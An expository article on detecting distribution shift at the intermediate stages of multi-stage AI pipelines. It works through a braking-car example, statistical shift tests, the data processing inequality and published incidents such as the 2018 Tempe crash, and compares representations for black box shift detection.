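# Monitoring the intermediate stages of AI pipelines for distribution shift

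## Staged AI systems, distribution shift and shift tests

Many AI systems consist of several components, each of which works on the output of the one before. Most of these components are learned models, which are programs that engineers fit to examples rather than write by hand. The examples come from a particular time and place. When the system runs later or elsewhere, its data may follow a different probability distribution. Statisticians call this change distribution shift, and a model that did well on the old data may do badly on the new. To detect shift, operators run monitors, which are statistical tests that compare incoming data with a stored sample from normal operation and raise an alert when the two no longer look alike.

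*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone with four such stages. A perception system locates the drone and detects what surrounds it, a prediction module forecasts how other objects will move, a planner picks a route, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes a software pipeline that also works in stages. It cleans New York taxi records, computes features from them and predicts whether a passenger will tip more than 20 per cent. Some AI systems have no separate stages, such as a household robot arm, also discussed by Sinha and colleagues, in which one network turns camera images directly into movements.

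For systems that do have stages, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, offer a compact notation. The whole system is a function f made of K stages,

f = f_K ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1,

which one reads from right to left: f_1 acts first. From the input x the first stage produces the intermediate result I_1 = f_1(x). Each later stage produces I_k = f_k(I_(k−1)), and the last one produces the final action a = f_K(I_(K−1)). A system with K stages therefore has K − 1 intermediate results.

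### The running example: a car that brakes

Take a car with three stages.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| f_1, object detector | camera image x | I_1, a list of objects with a box around each |
| f_2, distance estimator | I_1 | I_2, the class "near", "middle" or "far" for the nearest object |
| f_3, braking policy | I_2 | a, the command to brake or not to brake |

"Near" means that the car must brake now to stop in time. The policy brakes only for "near", so if the estimator starts to confuse "middle" with "far", the failure is silent because the car's behavior does not change.

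The example is slightly simpler than real systems. Production emergency braking mostly works on a list of tracked objects, according to *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own backup system keeps the laser measurements that fall inside the car's planned path, groups them into objects, tracks these, and outputs a yes-or-no request for hard braking. The closest published match to the example is the simulated car in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021). One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and a second turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking force. Other designs brake in steps. The controller in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022)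 goes from a warning through two levels of partial braking to full braking.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer, which machine-learning researchers call the label. In the car, X is the camera image and Y is the true distance class of the nearest object. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

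The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In a **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, engineers train a car's detector on daylight images, and the owner drives the car at night. A lorry ten metres ahead is just as near in the dark, but the images are unfamiliar and the detector may misread them.

In a **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, the owner used to drive on an empty motorway and now drives on it at rush hour. The label "near" becomes far more common, but a near car looks the same as before.

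In a **concept shift**, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, when the car's brake pads wear down, it needs more room to stop, so the correct answer for an image of a van 30 metres ahead changes from "middle" to "near".

Shankar and Parameswaran say that published definitions of shift types often conflict. Their own definition of covariate shift allows P(Y) to change along with P(X). Cai and colleagues study a version of concept shift in which P(Y) must stay fixed. Real shifts also mix types. When Hindy and colleagues moved a simulated taxiing aircraft to a new airport, the images changed, and so did the plane's deviations from the centreline because the new runway was wider.

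In a chain of stages, the type of a shift depends on the stage at which it is observed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. A faulty database join sets some users' activity counts to zero. The customers behave as before, and their real activity predicts departure as well as it ever did. But the model receives only the recorded counts, so it faces a concept shift, because a recorded zero no longer has the same relationship to departure as it had in training.

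Mistaking one for the other can lead to a wrong estimate of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues tried a standard method that estimates a model's current score by reweighting old labelled data, which is valid under covariate shift. When customer behaviour really had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. The same problem can occur in the car. At night the detector may outline only the lit part of a vehicle and draw its box too small. The distance estimator works from boxes, and small boxes previously came from distant cars, so it may overestimate the distance.

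### A shift is not an anomaly

If a mattress falls off a van in front of the car and no training image contained a mattress on a motorway, the detector may well miss it. The mattress is an anomaly, a single unusual input. It is not evidence that the distribution has changed, since rare things happen under any distribution. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that a claim about a distribution requires several samples. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can fail on a rare input even when the deployment distribution is identical to the training distribution.

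Anomalies and shifts call for different reactions because they leave different amounts of time. The car has to slow down for the mattress or fall back on another sensor within a second, whatever the statistics of the past month. A shift is a change across many trips, and sensible responses, such as retraining a model or replacing a camera, take hours or weeks and affect later trips. Luo and colleagues say explicitly that their shift detector is not meant to trigger safety measures in the middle of a run. A car therefore needs both a shift monitor and an anomaly detector.

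A shift test also depends on what counts as one observation. A camera takes thousands of images on a single trip, but they resemble one another, and Sinha and colleagues note that a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather per trip. A test that treats every image as independent will flag a shift whenever it rains. Luo and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole episode, such as one taxiing run of an aircraft, as one data point, and the natural equivalent for a car is one trip.

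### What a shift test consists of

A shift test needs reference data, new data, a statistic (a number that measures how far apart they are) and a threshold above which it raises an alert. Suppose the distance estimator output "near" in 10 per cent of cases during normal operation. The operator picks one random moment from each of 400 new trips, computes the share of "near" in this batch, and sets an alert for any share more than three percentage points away from 10 per cent. Without a shift, the share has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the test's **false alarm probability**, the chance that a batch triggers an alert when nothing has shifted, is about one in twenty. If traffic thickens and the true share rises to 16 per cent, the next full batch will trigger the alert with a probability of about 95 per cent. If it does, the **detection delay**, the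 number of observations between the start of the shift and the alert, is 400 trips.

The trouble starts when the operator repeats the test. After 30 batches without any shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. A monitor that runs for years therefore needs a guarantee that covers its whole life. Luo and colleagues call a test ε-sound if, in the absence of a shift,

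Pr(the test ever raises an alert) ≤ ε.

Here, "absence of a shift" means that the old and new data are exchangeable, so that every ordering of them is equally probable. Tests that use this definition usually keep a running score, called a test martingale, which grows as evidence of a shift accumulates.

No comparable guarantee exists for the delay. A shift can be arbitrarily small, and any test needs more data to detect a smaller shift. Luo and colleagues point out that only a test that always raises an alert could guarantee quick detection. They guarantee soundness and measure the delay by experiment.

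False alarms and delay pull against each other, and engineers have known this for about a century. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's rule raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits, which made it simple and slow to notice small changes. Page's later rule added up evidence over time. Work in this tradition often limits false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm, instead of by a probability. If that number must be at least γ, then for large γ the average delay of even the best test is roughly

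log γ / I,

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old.

If the mean of a normally distributed quantity shifts by half a standard deviation, then I = 0.125, and the formula gives a delay of about 55 observations at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the delay only to about 74, while doubling the size of the shift cuts it from 55 to about 14. The delay is therefore much more sensitive to the size of the shift than to the false alarm rate. These figures are optimistic because the best test uses both distributions, and in practice the distribution of the shifted data is not known in advance.

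Limiting ε is the stricter of the two ways to limit false alarms. An average run length of 1,000 trips allows a false alarm about every thousand trips for as long as the car is on the road, whereas an ε of 1 per cent means that most cars never have one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that, for shifts in a mean, the stricter limit adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

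### Why monitors watch distributions instead of errors

Operators want to know whether the system has begun to make more mistakes, but counting mistakes takes labels, which are mostly missing or late in deployment. For example, nobody measures the true distance to the car ahead on an ordinary drive. The manufacturer would have to add a better sensor or pay people to annotate images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives the scarcity and cost of labels as the general reasons why error-based monitoring is hard. Crashes would be informative, but Sinha and colleagues observe that reliable systems almost never fail outright, even when their learned parts err often.

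In other cases, labels arrive late. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that is discovered only through an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loans that default months after the decision to lend. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the delay at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and up to years for clinical predictions.

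Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show that waiting for labels can delay an alarm or prevent it from going off. They built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and weakened the link between a respondent's work problems and whether that person sought treatment, in 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to a five-point drop went off at step 6 when labels arrived at once and at step 10 when they took a week. It never went off when labels took a month or a year. With the month's delay, this was partly because the simulation stopped at step 20 and the alarm was due at step 24. Even an alarm at step 24 would have meant about 40 days of bad predictions instead of 10.

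So operators monitor distributions, which doesn't require labels. This substitute can both raise false alarms and miss real failures. Many shifts are harmless, but a test that reacts to every change will report them too, a weakness that *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds in existing shift detectors. Shankar and Parameswaran describe engineers who test each of thousands of features separately and then don't know what to do when a handful of the results are significant.

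Conversely, input monitors cannot detect a pure concept shift, because it leaves the inputs unchanged. Lafrance and colleagues ran several common input monitors during their simulated decline, and none raised a reliable alarm. Solozobov injected artificial shifts into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. His label-free indicators caught every shift that changed the inputs but missed the concept shift.

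Moving the monitor to another stage does not solve this problem. Each stage is a fixed function of its input, so if the distribution of x stays the same, so do the distributions of I_1, I_2 and a. Detecting such a shift requires at least a small sample of labels. The car is an exception because its actions affect what it sees next. With worn brakes, it stops closer to the vehicle in front, so the images eventually change.

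### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can check the input, an intermediate result or the final action. A pipeline with K stages has K + 1 possible positions for a monitor. The car has four: the image, the object list, the distance class and the brake command. Hindy and colleagues define a test of the same form for each position. The test for stage k compares what the first k stages produce now with what they produced on the reference data.

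Tests at different stages respond to different events. A test on the images will react to nightfall, whether or not the detector still works well in the dark. A test on the distance class will react to rush hour, and also to a detector whose boxes have become too small. A test on the brake command reacts only when the car brakes more or less often than before. This is closest to what the passengers care about, but the test may react late. Luo and colleagues compare monitoring final performance to watching a bolt that slowly works loose but holds until it falls out. They add that well-built systems compensate for the errors of their parts, so trouble in one component can stay hidden until several go wrong together.

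## How a middle stage fails while the final output looks normal

### Later stages compensate until they cannot

An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how a pipeline's inputs can shift while its final output still looks normal. Their robot floated almost without friction on a granite table, imitating a spacecraft that docks repeatedly. A neural network estimated the robot's position from camera images of a docking target. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements over time, smoothed the estimates, and a controller used them to steer. After each run, the researchers laid one more white strip across the target. The robot kept arriving within 10 cm of its goal until run 30, when it failed. A monitor on the camera images had raised an alert at run 21, but a log of only successes and failures would have shown no problem for 29 runs. This was a single sequence on one robot,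 and two older tests that also used the images gave no alert before the failure, so the chance of an early warning depends on the test.

Compensation also makes the eventual failure sudden. Suppose the car's detector processes ten frames a second and misses the vehicle ahead in some of them. A single miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, because the next frame usually picks up the vehicle, but ten misses in a row delay it by a full second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. If misses were independent, a detector with a 50 per cent miss rate would miss any given ten frames in a row about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), and one with an 80 per cent miss rate would do so about once in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Raising the miss rate from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore make the dangerous delay about a hundred times as common. Real misses cluster, since the same glare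 lasts for several frames, so the dangerous delay appears at lower miss rates than this calculation suggests.

Language models can also compensate for errors. In August and September 2025, three software bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked another of the bugs, which surfaced when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Engineers may therefore not know that an old patch is compensating for a fault.

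*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) constructs a scenario in which the external tools that an AI agent calls return incomplete data more and more often. The share of incomplete responses rises from 4 to 58 per cent, while accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.84. At the first step of the decline, incomplete responses have already reached 22 per cent, but accuracy has fallen by only one point, which a team would attribute to ordinary variation. The scenario illustrates how a middle stage can fail while the final output looks normal, but because it is constructed, it does not show how common this is.

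### A coarse action discards the change

An error can also go uncorrected without affecting the final action, because the action has fewer possible values than the result before it. For example, the car's braking policy turns three distance classes into two commands, so mistaking "middle" for "far" doesn't change the command.

Hindy and colleagues rely on a similar effect to diagnose faults. They expect a degrading camera on a taxiing aircraft to make the images grainier without changing the distribution of the plane's deviations from the centreline. An alert on the images but not on the deviations therefore suggests a camera fault. When they added noise to simulated images, the alert came after about 15 samples on average. The diagnosis is sound as long as the expectation holds, but individual outputs can be wrong even when their distribution is unchanged.

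Summary scores lose information in the same way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy measures only whether answers are correct, so it did not reflect that they had become much more alike.

### Opposite errors cancel in the totals

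Return to the car and suppose that, in normal operation, its distance estimator is always right. It outputs "near" for 10 per cent of the moments sampled, "middle" for 30 per cent and "far" for 60 per cent. Then the owner starts driving at night. Some near vehicles get boxes that are too small, as described earlier, and read "middle". Around other vehicles the glare of the headlights makes the boxes too large, so some middle objects read "near" and many far ones read "middle". The true distances have the same distribution as before. In percentage points of all moments:

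| True distance | Reading "near" | Reading "middle" | Reading "far" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| middle | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| far | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| All readings | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |

The car still brakes 10 per cent of the time. But half of that braking is for objects that don't require it, and the car fails to brake for half of the objects that do.

One can measure how visible this is at each stage with the **total variation distance**, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event. For a finite number of classes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

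TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

At the distance stage, the readings shift from 10/30/60 to 10/60/30, a total variation distance of ½ (0 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. At the action stage, the split between braking and not braking is 10/90 both before and after, so the total variation distance is 0. A monitor on the brake command therefore can't detect the shift, however long it runs, even though the change in the readings is large.

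The monitor on the readings owes its success to the 30 points of far objects that read "middle", and those errors are harmless for braking. Take them away and leave the two errors that matter:

| True distance | Reading "near" | Reading "middle" | Reading "far" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| middle | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| far | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All readings | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

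The readings and the brake commands now each have the same distribution as in normal operation, but half of the braking is still wrong. No test of the readings alone or the brake commands alone can detect this, regardless of the statistic or the amount of data. A test on the object list might detect it if the overall distribution of box sizes has changed. Otherwise, the operator needs some correct labels or a consistency check against another component, such as a radar that measures the same distance.

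Exact cancellation is artificial, but a monitor can also miss errors that only roughly cancel. Suppose near objects misclassified as "middle" make up 5 per cent of all cases, and middle objects misclassified as "near" make up 4 per cent. The car then brakes 9 per cent of the time instead of 10. The batch test described earlier would raise an alert in about 7 per cent of batches, hardly more than the 5 per cent when nothing is wrong.

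### The data processing inequality

In the example the distance between old and new distributions shrank from 0.30 to 0 on the way to the action. It can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow. This is the **data processing inequality**. Let P and Q be the old and new distributions of an intermediate result I, and let g be the next stage, which receives only I. Write g(P) and g(Q) for the resulting distributions of its output. Then

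TV(g(P), g(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

To prove this, let B be any set of outputs. The output lies in B exactly when I lies in the set A = {i : g(i) ∈ B}. The probability of B therefore changes by |P(A) − Q(A)|, which is at most TV(P, Q) by definition. This bound holds for every B, including the one with the largest change.

If the stage makes random choices, one can treat the random draw as a second input. As long as the draw is independent of I and has the same distribution in both periods, it adds nothing to the distance, and the proof still holds.

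In the car example, the probability of the reading "middle" rose by 30 points, the largest change for any event. Neither brake command corresponds to "middle" alone. The car brakes when the reading is "near" and doesn't brake when it is "middle" or "far", and the probabilities of those two outcomes didn't change.

The same inequality holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines the detection delay of the best possible test. In the first table, the divergence is 0.21 at the distance stage, so the formula log γ / I gives a delay of about 33 trips at one false alarm per 1,000 observations. At the action stage, the divergence is 0 and the delay is infinite. With equal false alarm limits, the formula never gives a later stage a shorter delay than the stage that feeds it.

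The inequality applies only if the later stage is the same in both periods and has no input other than the middle stage's output. It does not cover a pipeline in which engineers updated the braking policy between the two periods. A policy that uses the car's speed as well as the distance can start to brake more often because the owner drives faster, even if the distance readings have not changed. For such a policy, the inequality applies to distance and speed taken together.

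The inequality does not prove that an alert at an earlier stage signals a problem. The readings would also be 10/60/30 if traffic had become heavier, middle objects had replaced half of the far ones, and the estimator had read them all correctly. The total variation distance would again be 0.30, but the shift would be harmless.

A test on an earlier stage will not necessarily work better. The inequality compares complete distributions, but a monitor has only a sample and can miss a small shift. Earlier results also tend to be larger and harder to test. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues of an aircraft taxiing from day into night, an older method applied to the raw images missed the shift in 34 of 100 trials. The same method missed it once when applied to features that a neural network had extracted from the images, and its average delay fell from 161 time steps to 37. Because the features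 are a function of the images, their day and night distributions cannot be further apart than those of the images, but they were easier for that test to compare.

### A fluent last stage hides a bad input

When the last stage of a pipeline writes text, fluent prose can hide an earlier failure. Many systems that answer questions from a collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer from them. If the search component retrieves the wrong passage, the model can still write as fluently as it would from the right one.

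*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of several commercial systems. CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Google's Gemini gave 70, excluding answers to planted questions that the documents could not answer. Of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers, 98 per cent cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages attached. Checking only that each answer had a source would have missed nearly all of these errors. In a third of one system's failures in a pilot run, the system answered wrongly or declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the right answer, so the search component was not the only cause of failure.

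*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) ran a cleaner test of bad input by giving models misleading passages for questions they could already answer on their own. The passages often led the models to wrong answers, which the models stated with more confidence as the share of misleading text grew. An operator using confidence as a warning signal would therefore have been falsely reassured. Missing evidence can have a similar effect, as in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), where many models given too little information produced plausible answers that had no support in the documents.

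Earlier stages may still contain signs of a problem that the final output doesn't show. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of one hidden layer, which are numbers a language model computes on the way to its answer. Across 16 models, the classifier could distinguish between sufficient, insufficient and contradictory retrieved evidence. The smaller models tended to answer whether or not the evidence was sufficient.

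Averaging confidence across a pipeline's steps can also hide a bad first step. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* describes a five-step process that begins by identifying the person or company a request concerns. In one scenario, the mean confidence across the five steps was 0.762, which looks acceptable. But the last four steps averaged 0.875, so the first must have been about 0.31. The later steps had high confidence scores even though the system had little confidence that it had identified the right person or company.

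The frequency of these failures is hard to estimate. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that a silent failure returns the normal success code and passes every health check, so it seldom enters the incident records used to compute failure rates. One of the few detailed records is *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers eight weeks of operation of a system of language model agents. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although the defences stopped 87 per cent of them from recurring. The best detector was a person reading what the system sent out. The failures that lasted longest occurred where simple components connected, even though each component worked correctly.

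### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

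The car's software detected objects and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It used each object's class and earlier positions to predict its path, then planned the car's route around those paths.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | 44.3 |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 44.6 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 44.8 |
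| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane | 44.8 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane | 44.7 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 44.6 |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane | 44.6 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 43.8 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 43.2 |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, and without them it could not work out that she was moving sideways. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. When it kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. The planner's response was reasonable given these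 predictions, in which nothing was about to cross the road.

From outside, the car appeared to be driving normally. Its speed stayed between 44 and 45 mph until at least 2.5 seconds before impact, then fell slightly for a planned right turn. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. By the time it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to steer around the pedestrian. The software then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid hard braking on false alarms. When the delay ended, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake fully when it could no longer avoid a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

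This middle-stage failure was partly a design failure. The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and engineers had designed it to drop the tracking history. The NTSB named as the probable cause the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

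Nobody measured a distribution shift at Tempe, and there is reason to doubt that one occurred. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If such pedestrians had caused the same flickering classes on earlier trips, the flickering would have been part of the reference data, and a shift monitor would have treated it as normal. Shift monitors only detect stages that have become worse, so a stage that was always bad has to be found by testing before deployment.

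Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Several recent incidents have the same structure. The clearest is a collision between a passenger car and an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), attributes the collision to the prediction stage. When another car crept out of a driveway and stopped, a robotaxi travelling faster than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull into its lane. The robotaxi then planned its path around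 that prediction and could not react in time when the car stayed where it was. Nobody was hurt. The notice lists "Not Applicable" under warnings that might precede the fault.

A month later Zoox recalled the software again, this time because of a tracking problem. An e-scooter rider in San Francisco had run into a stationary robotaxi and fallen beside it, and the robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle at or near a standstill could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. When the tracker loses a person, the planner chooses a path as if no one were there.

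An error at Anthropic in 2026 resembles the discarded tracking history at Tempe. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps its earlier reasoning so that the model can later see why it made a change. On 26 March, engineers released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing its tasks. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

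A person can also produce the wrong intermediate result. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A monitor that covers only the learned stages would not check the assistant's answer.

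None of these accounts reports a measured distribution shift. The failures came from software faults, situations the software handled badly and, in Austin, a human mistake. They are evidence that middle stages fail in this way, but they do not show how often a shift is the cause.

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show that a car's final action can reveal little about which stage failed. On 20 April, a car drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car had detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. In April and May, other Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, seven of them on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that these cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction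 zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and the software update addressed both.

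## Choosing which intermediate results to monitor

An operator could monitor the car at four positions, and at each one could record the result itself, the activations of the network that produced it, or that network's confidence. Testing everything would cause many more false alarms, so the operator has to choose. It is easiest to choose the position first, then the form of the data, and then whether to test a result alone or together with another.

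### Early or late in the chain

By the data processing inequality, later stages of a pipeline cannot add evidence of a shift and may lose some, which is a reason to monitor early. But early results have many components, and among thousands a few will look unusual by chance, so a test that compares each component separately must require stronger evidence from every one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm probability by the number of components. In a 5 per cent test on a small image with 784 pixels, a pixel counts as changed only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in about 16,000 tests. For ten class probabilities computed from the same image, the limit is once in 200.

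Early results also contain more harmless variation. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found an example in *Failing Loudly*. The training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, should come from the same distribution, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A test on the pixels distinguished the two sets of sixes with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold, yet the researchers' own check classed the difference as harmless.

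Late results need less data to test, but they retain little of the information in the earlier results. A few hundred trips are enough to test the brake command.

Whether a monitor near the start or the end of the pipeline detects a shift sooner depends on the kind of shift. When Hindy and colleagues added noise to the taxiing aircraft's images, the monitor on the images raised an alert on average about 11 samples before the monitor on the deviations from the centreline. At a new airport, the deviation monitor was about six samples faster. An operator who expects both kinds of shift therefore needs a monitor near each end.

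### Black box shift detection

If a late result is much easier to test, it is useful to know when testing it is enough. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) answers this for classifiers. In its example, a hospital trains a model in August to recognise pneumonia on X-rays. For months the model flags about 0.1 per cent of patients, but in January it flags 5 per cent. Since the model is the same, the patients' X-rays must have changed. The method is called **black box shift detection** because it uses only the model's predictions.

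The mathematics assumes a label shift. Since each class still looks the same, the classifier makes the same kinds of error on it as it did on the reference data. Write y for the true class, ŷ for the prediction, P for probabilities in the reference period and Q for probabilities now. Then

Q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P(ŷ = i | y = j) Q(y = j).

The probabilities P(ŷ = i | y = j) form the classifier's **confusion matrix**. If this matrix is invertible, only one set of class frequencies can produce a given set of prediction frequencies. The prediction frequencies therefore change if and only if the class frequencies do, provided that the reference data contain every class that occurs in deployment. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased.

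To see how the condition can fail, imagine a distance estimator that recognises near objects perfectly but can't distinguish "middle" from "far":

| | True "near" | True "middle" | True "far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "near" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads "middle" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads "far" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. When the true distances are 10 per cent near, 30 per cent middle and 60 per cent far, the readings are 10 per cent near, 45 per cent middle and 45 per cent far. If traffic gets heavier and the true distances become 10/60/30, the readings do not change.

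Lipton and colleagues suggest two solutions. The operator can merge the classes that the model confuses, but then can't detect when one of them replaces another. Alternatively, the operator can record the model's probabilities instead of its final choice. Suppose the estimator gives "middle" an average probability of 0.6 when the object is at middle distance and 0.4 when it is far away. The average probability of "middle" over all trips then rises from 0.42 to 0.48 in the thicker traffic, which a test can detect with enough data.

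The test also needs much more data when the matrix is close to having no inverse. The smallest singular value of the matrix measures how close it is, and an operator can calculate this value from labelled reference data before deployment. Lipton and colleagues recommend it as a criterion for choosing between models. In their experiments with MNIST, a classifier trained for five passes through the data had a larger value than one trained for a single pass, and it detected the removal of a digit more reliably.

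The guarantee covers only label shift, so it does not rule out the cancelling errors described earlier. For shifts in general, a change in the predictions proves that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change while the predictions stay the same.

### The *Failing Loudly* comparison

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well the method works when its assumption does not hold. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and simulated ten kinds of shift. Some changed the images by adding noise at three strengths, by rotating, moving and enlarging them at three levels of severity, or by making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. One removed images of a single class. Two changed both the images and the class frequencies. Most shifts affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the relevant images, and the tests used between 10 and 10,000 new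 images.

The researchers then compared eight representations of the data. Besides the raw pixels, these included principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most, and autoencoders, networks that compress images. Two others were the class probabilities and the predicted class from an ordinary image classifier. Another was a domain classifier, a network that learns to distinguish old images from new ones. The table shows, for six of the eight, the percentage of simulated shifts detected at a significance level of 5 per cent.

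| Representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Class probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted class only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The class probabilities detected shift best at every sample size, although most of the shifts were not label shifts. They did far better than the predicted class. A system that logs only the predicted class loses this advantage needlessly, because the same network has already computed the probabilities.

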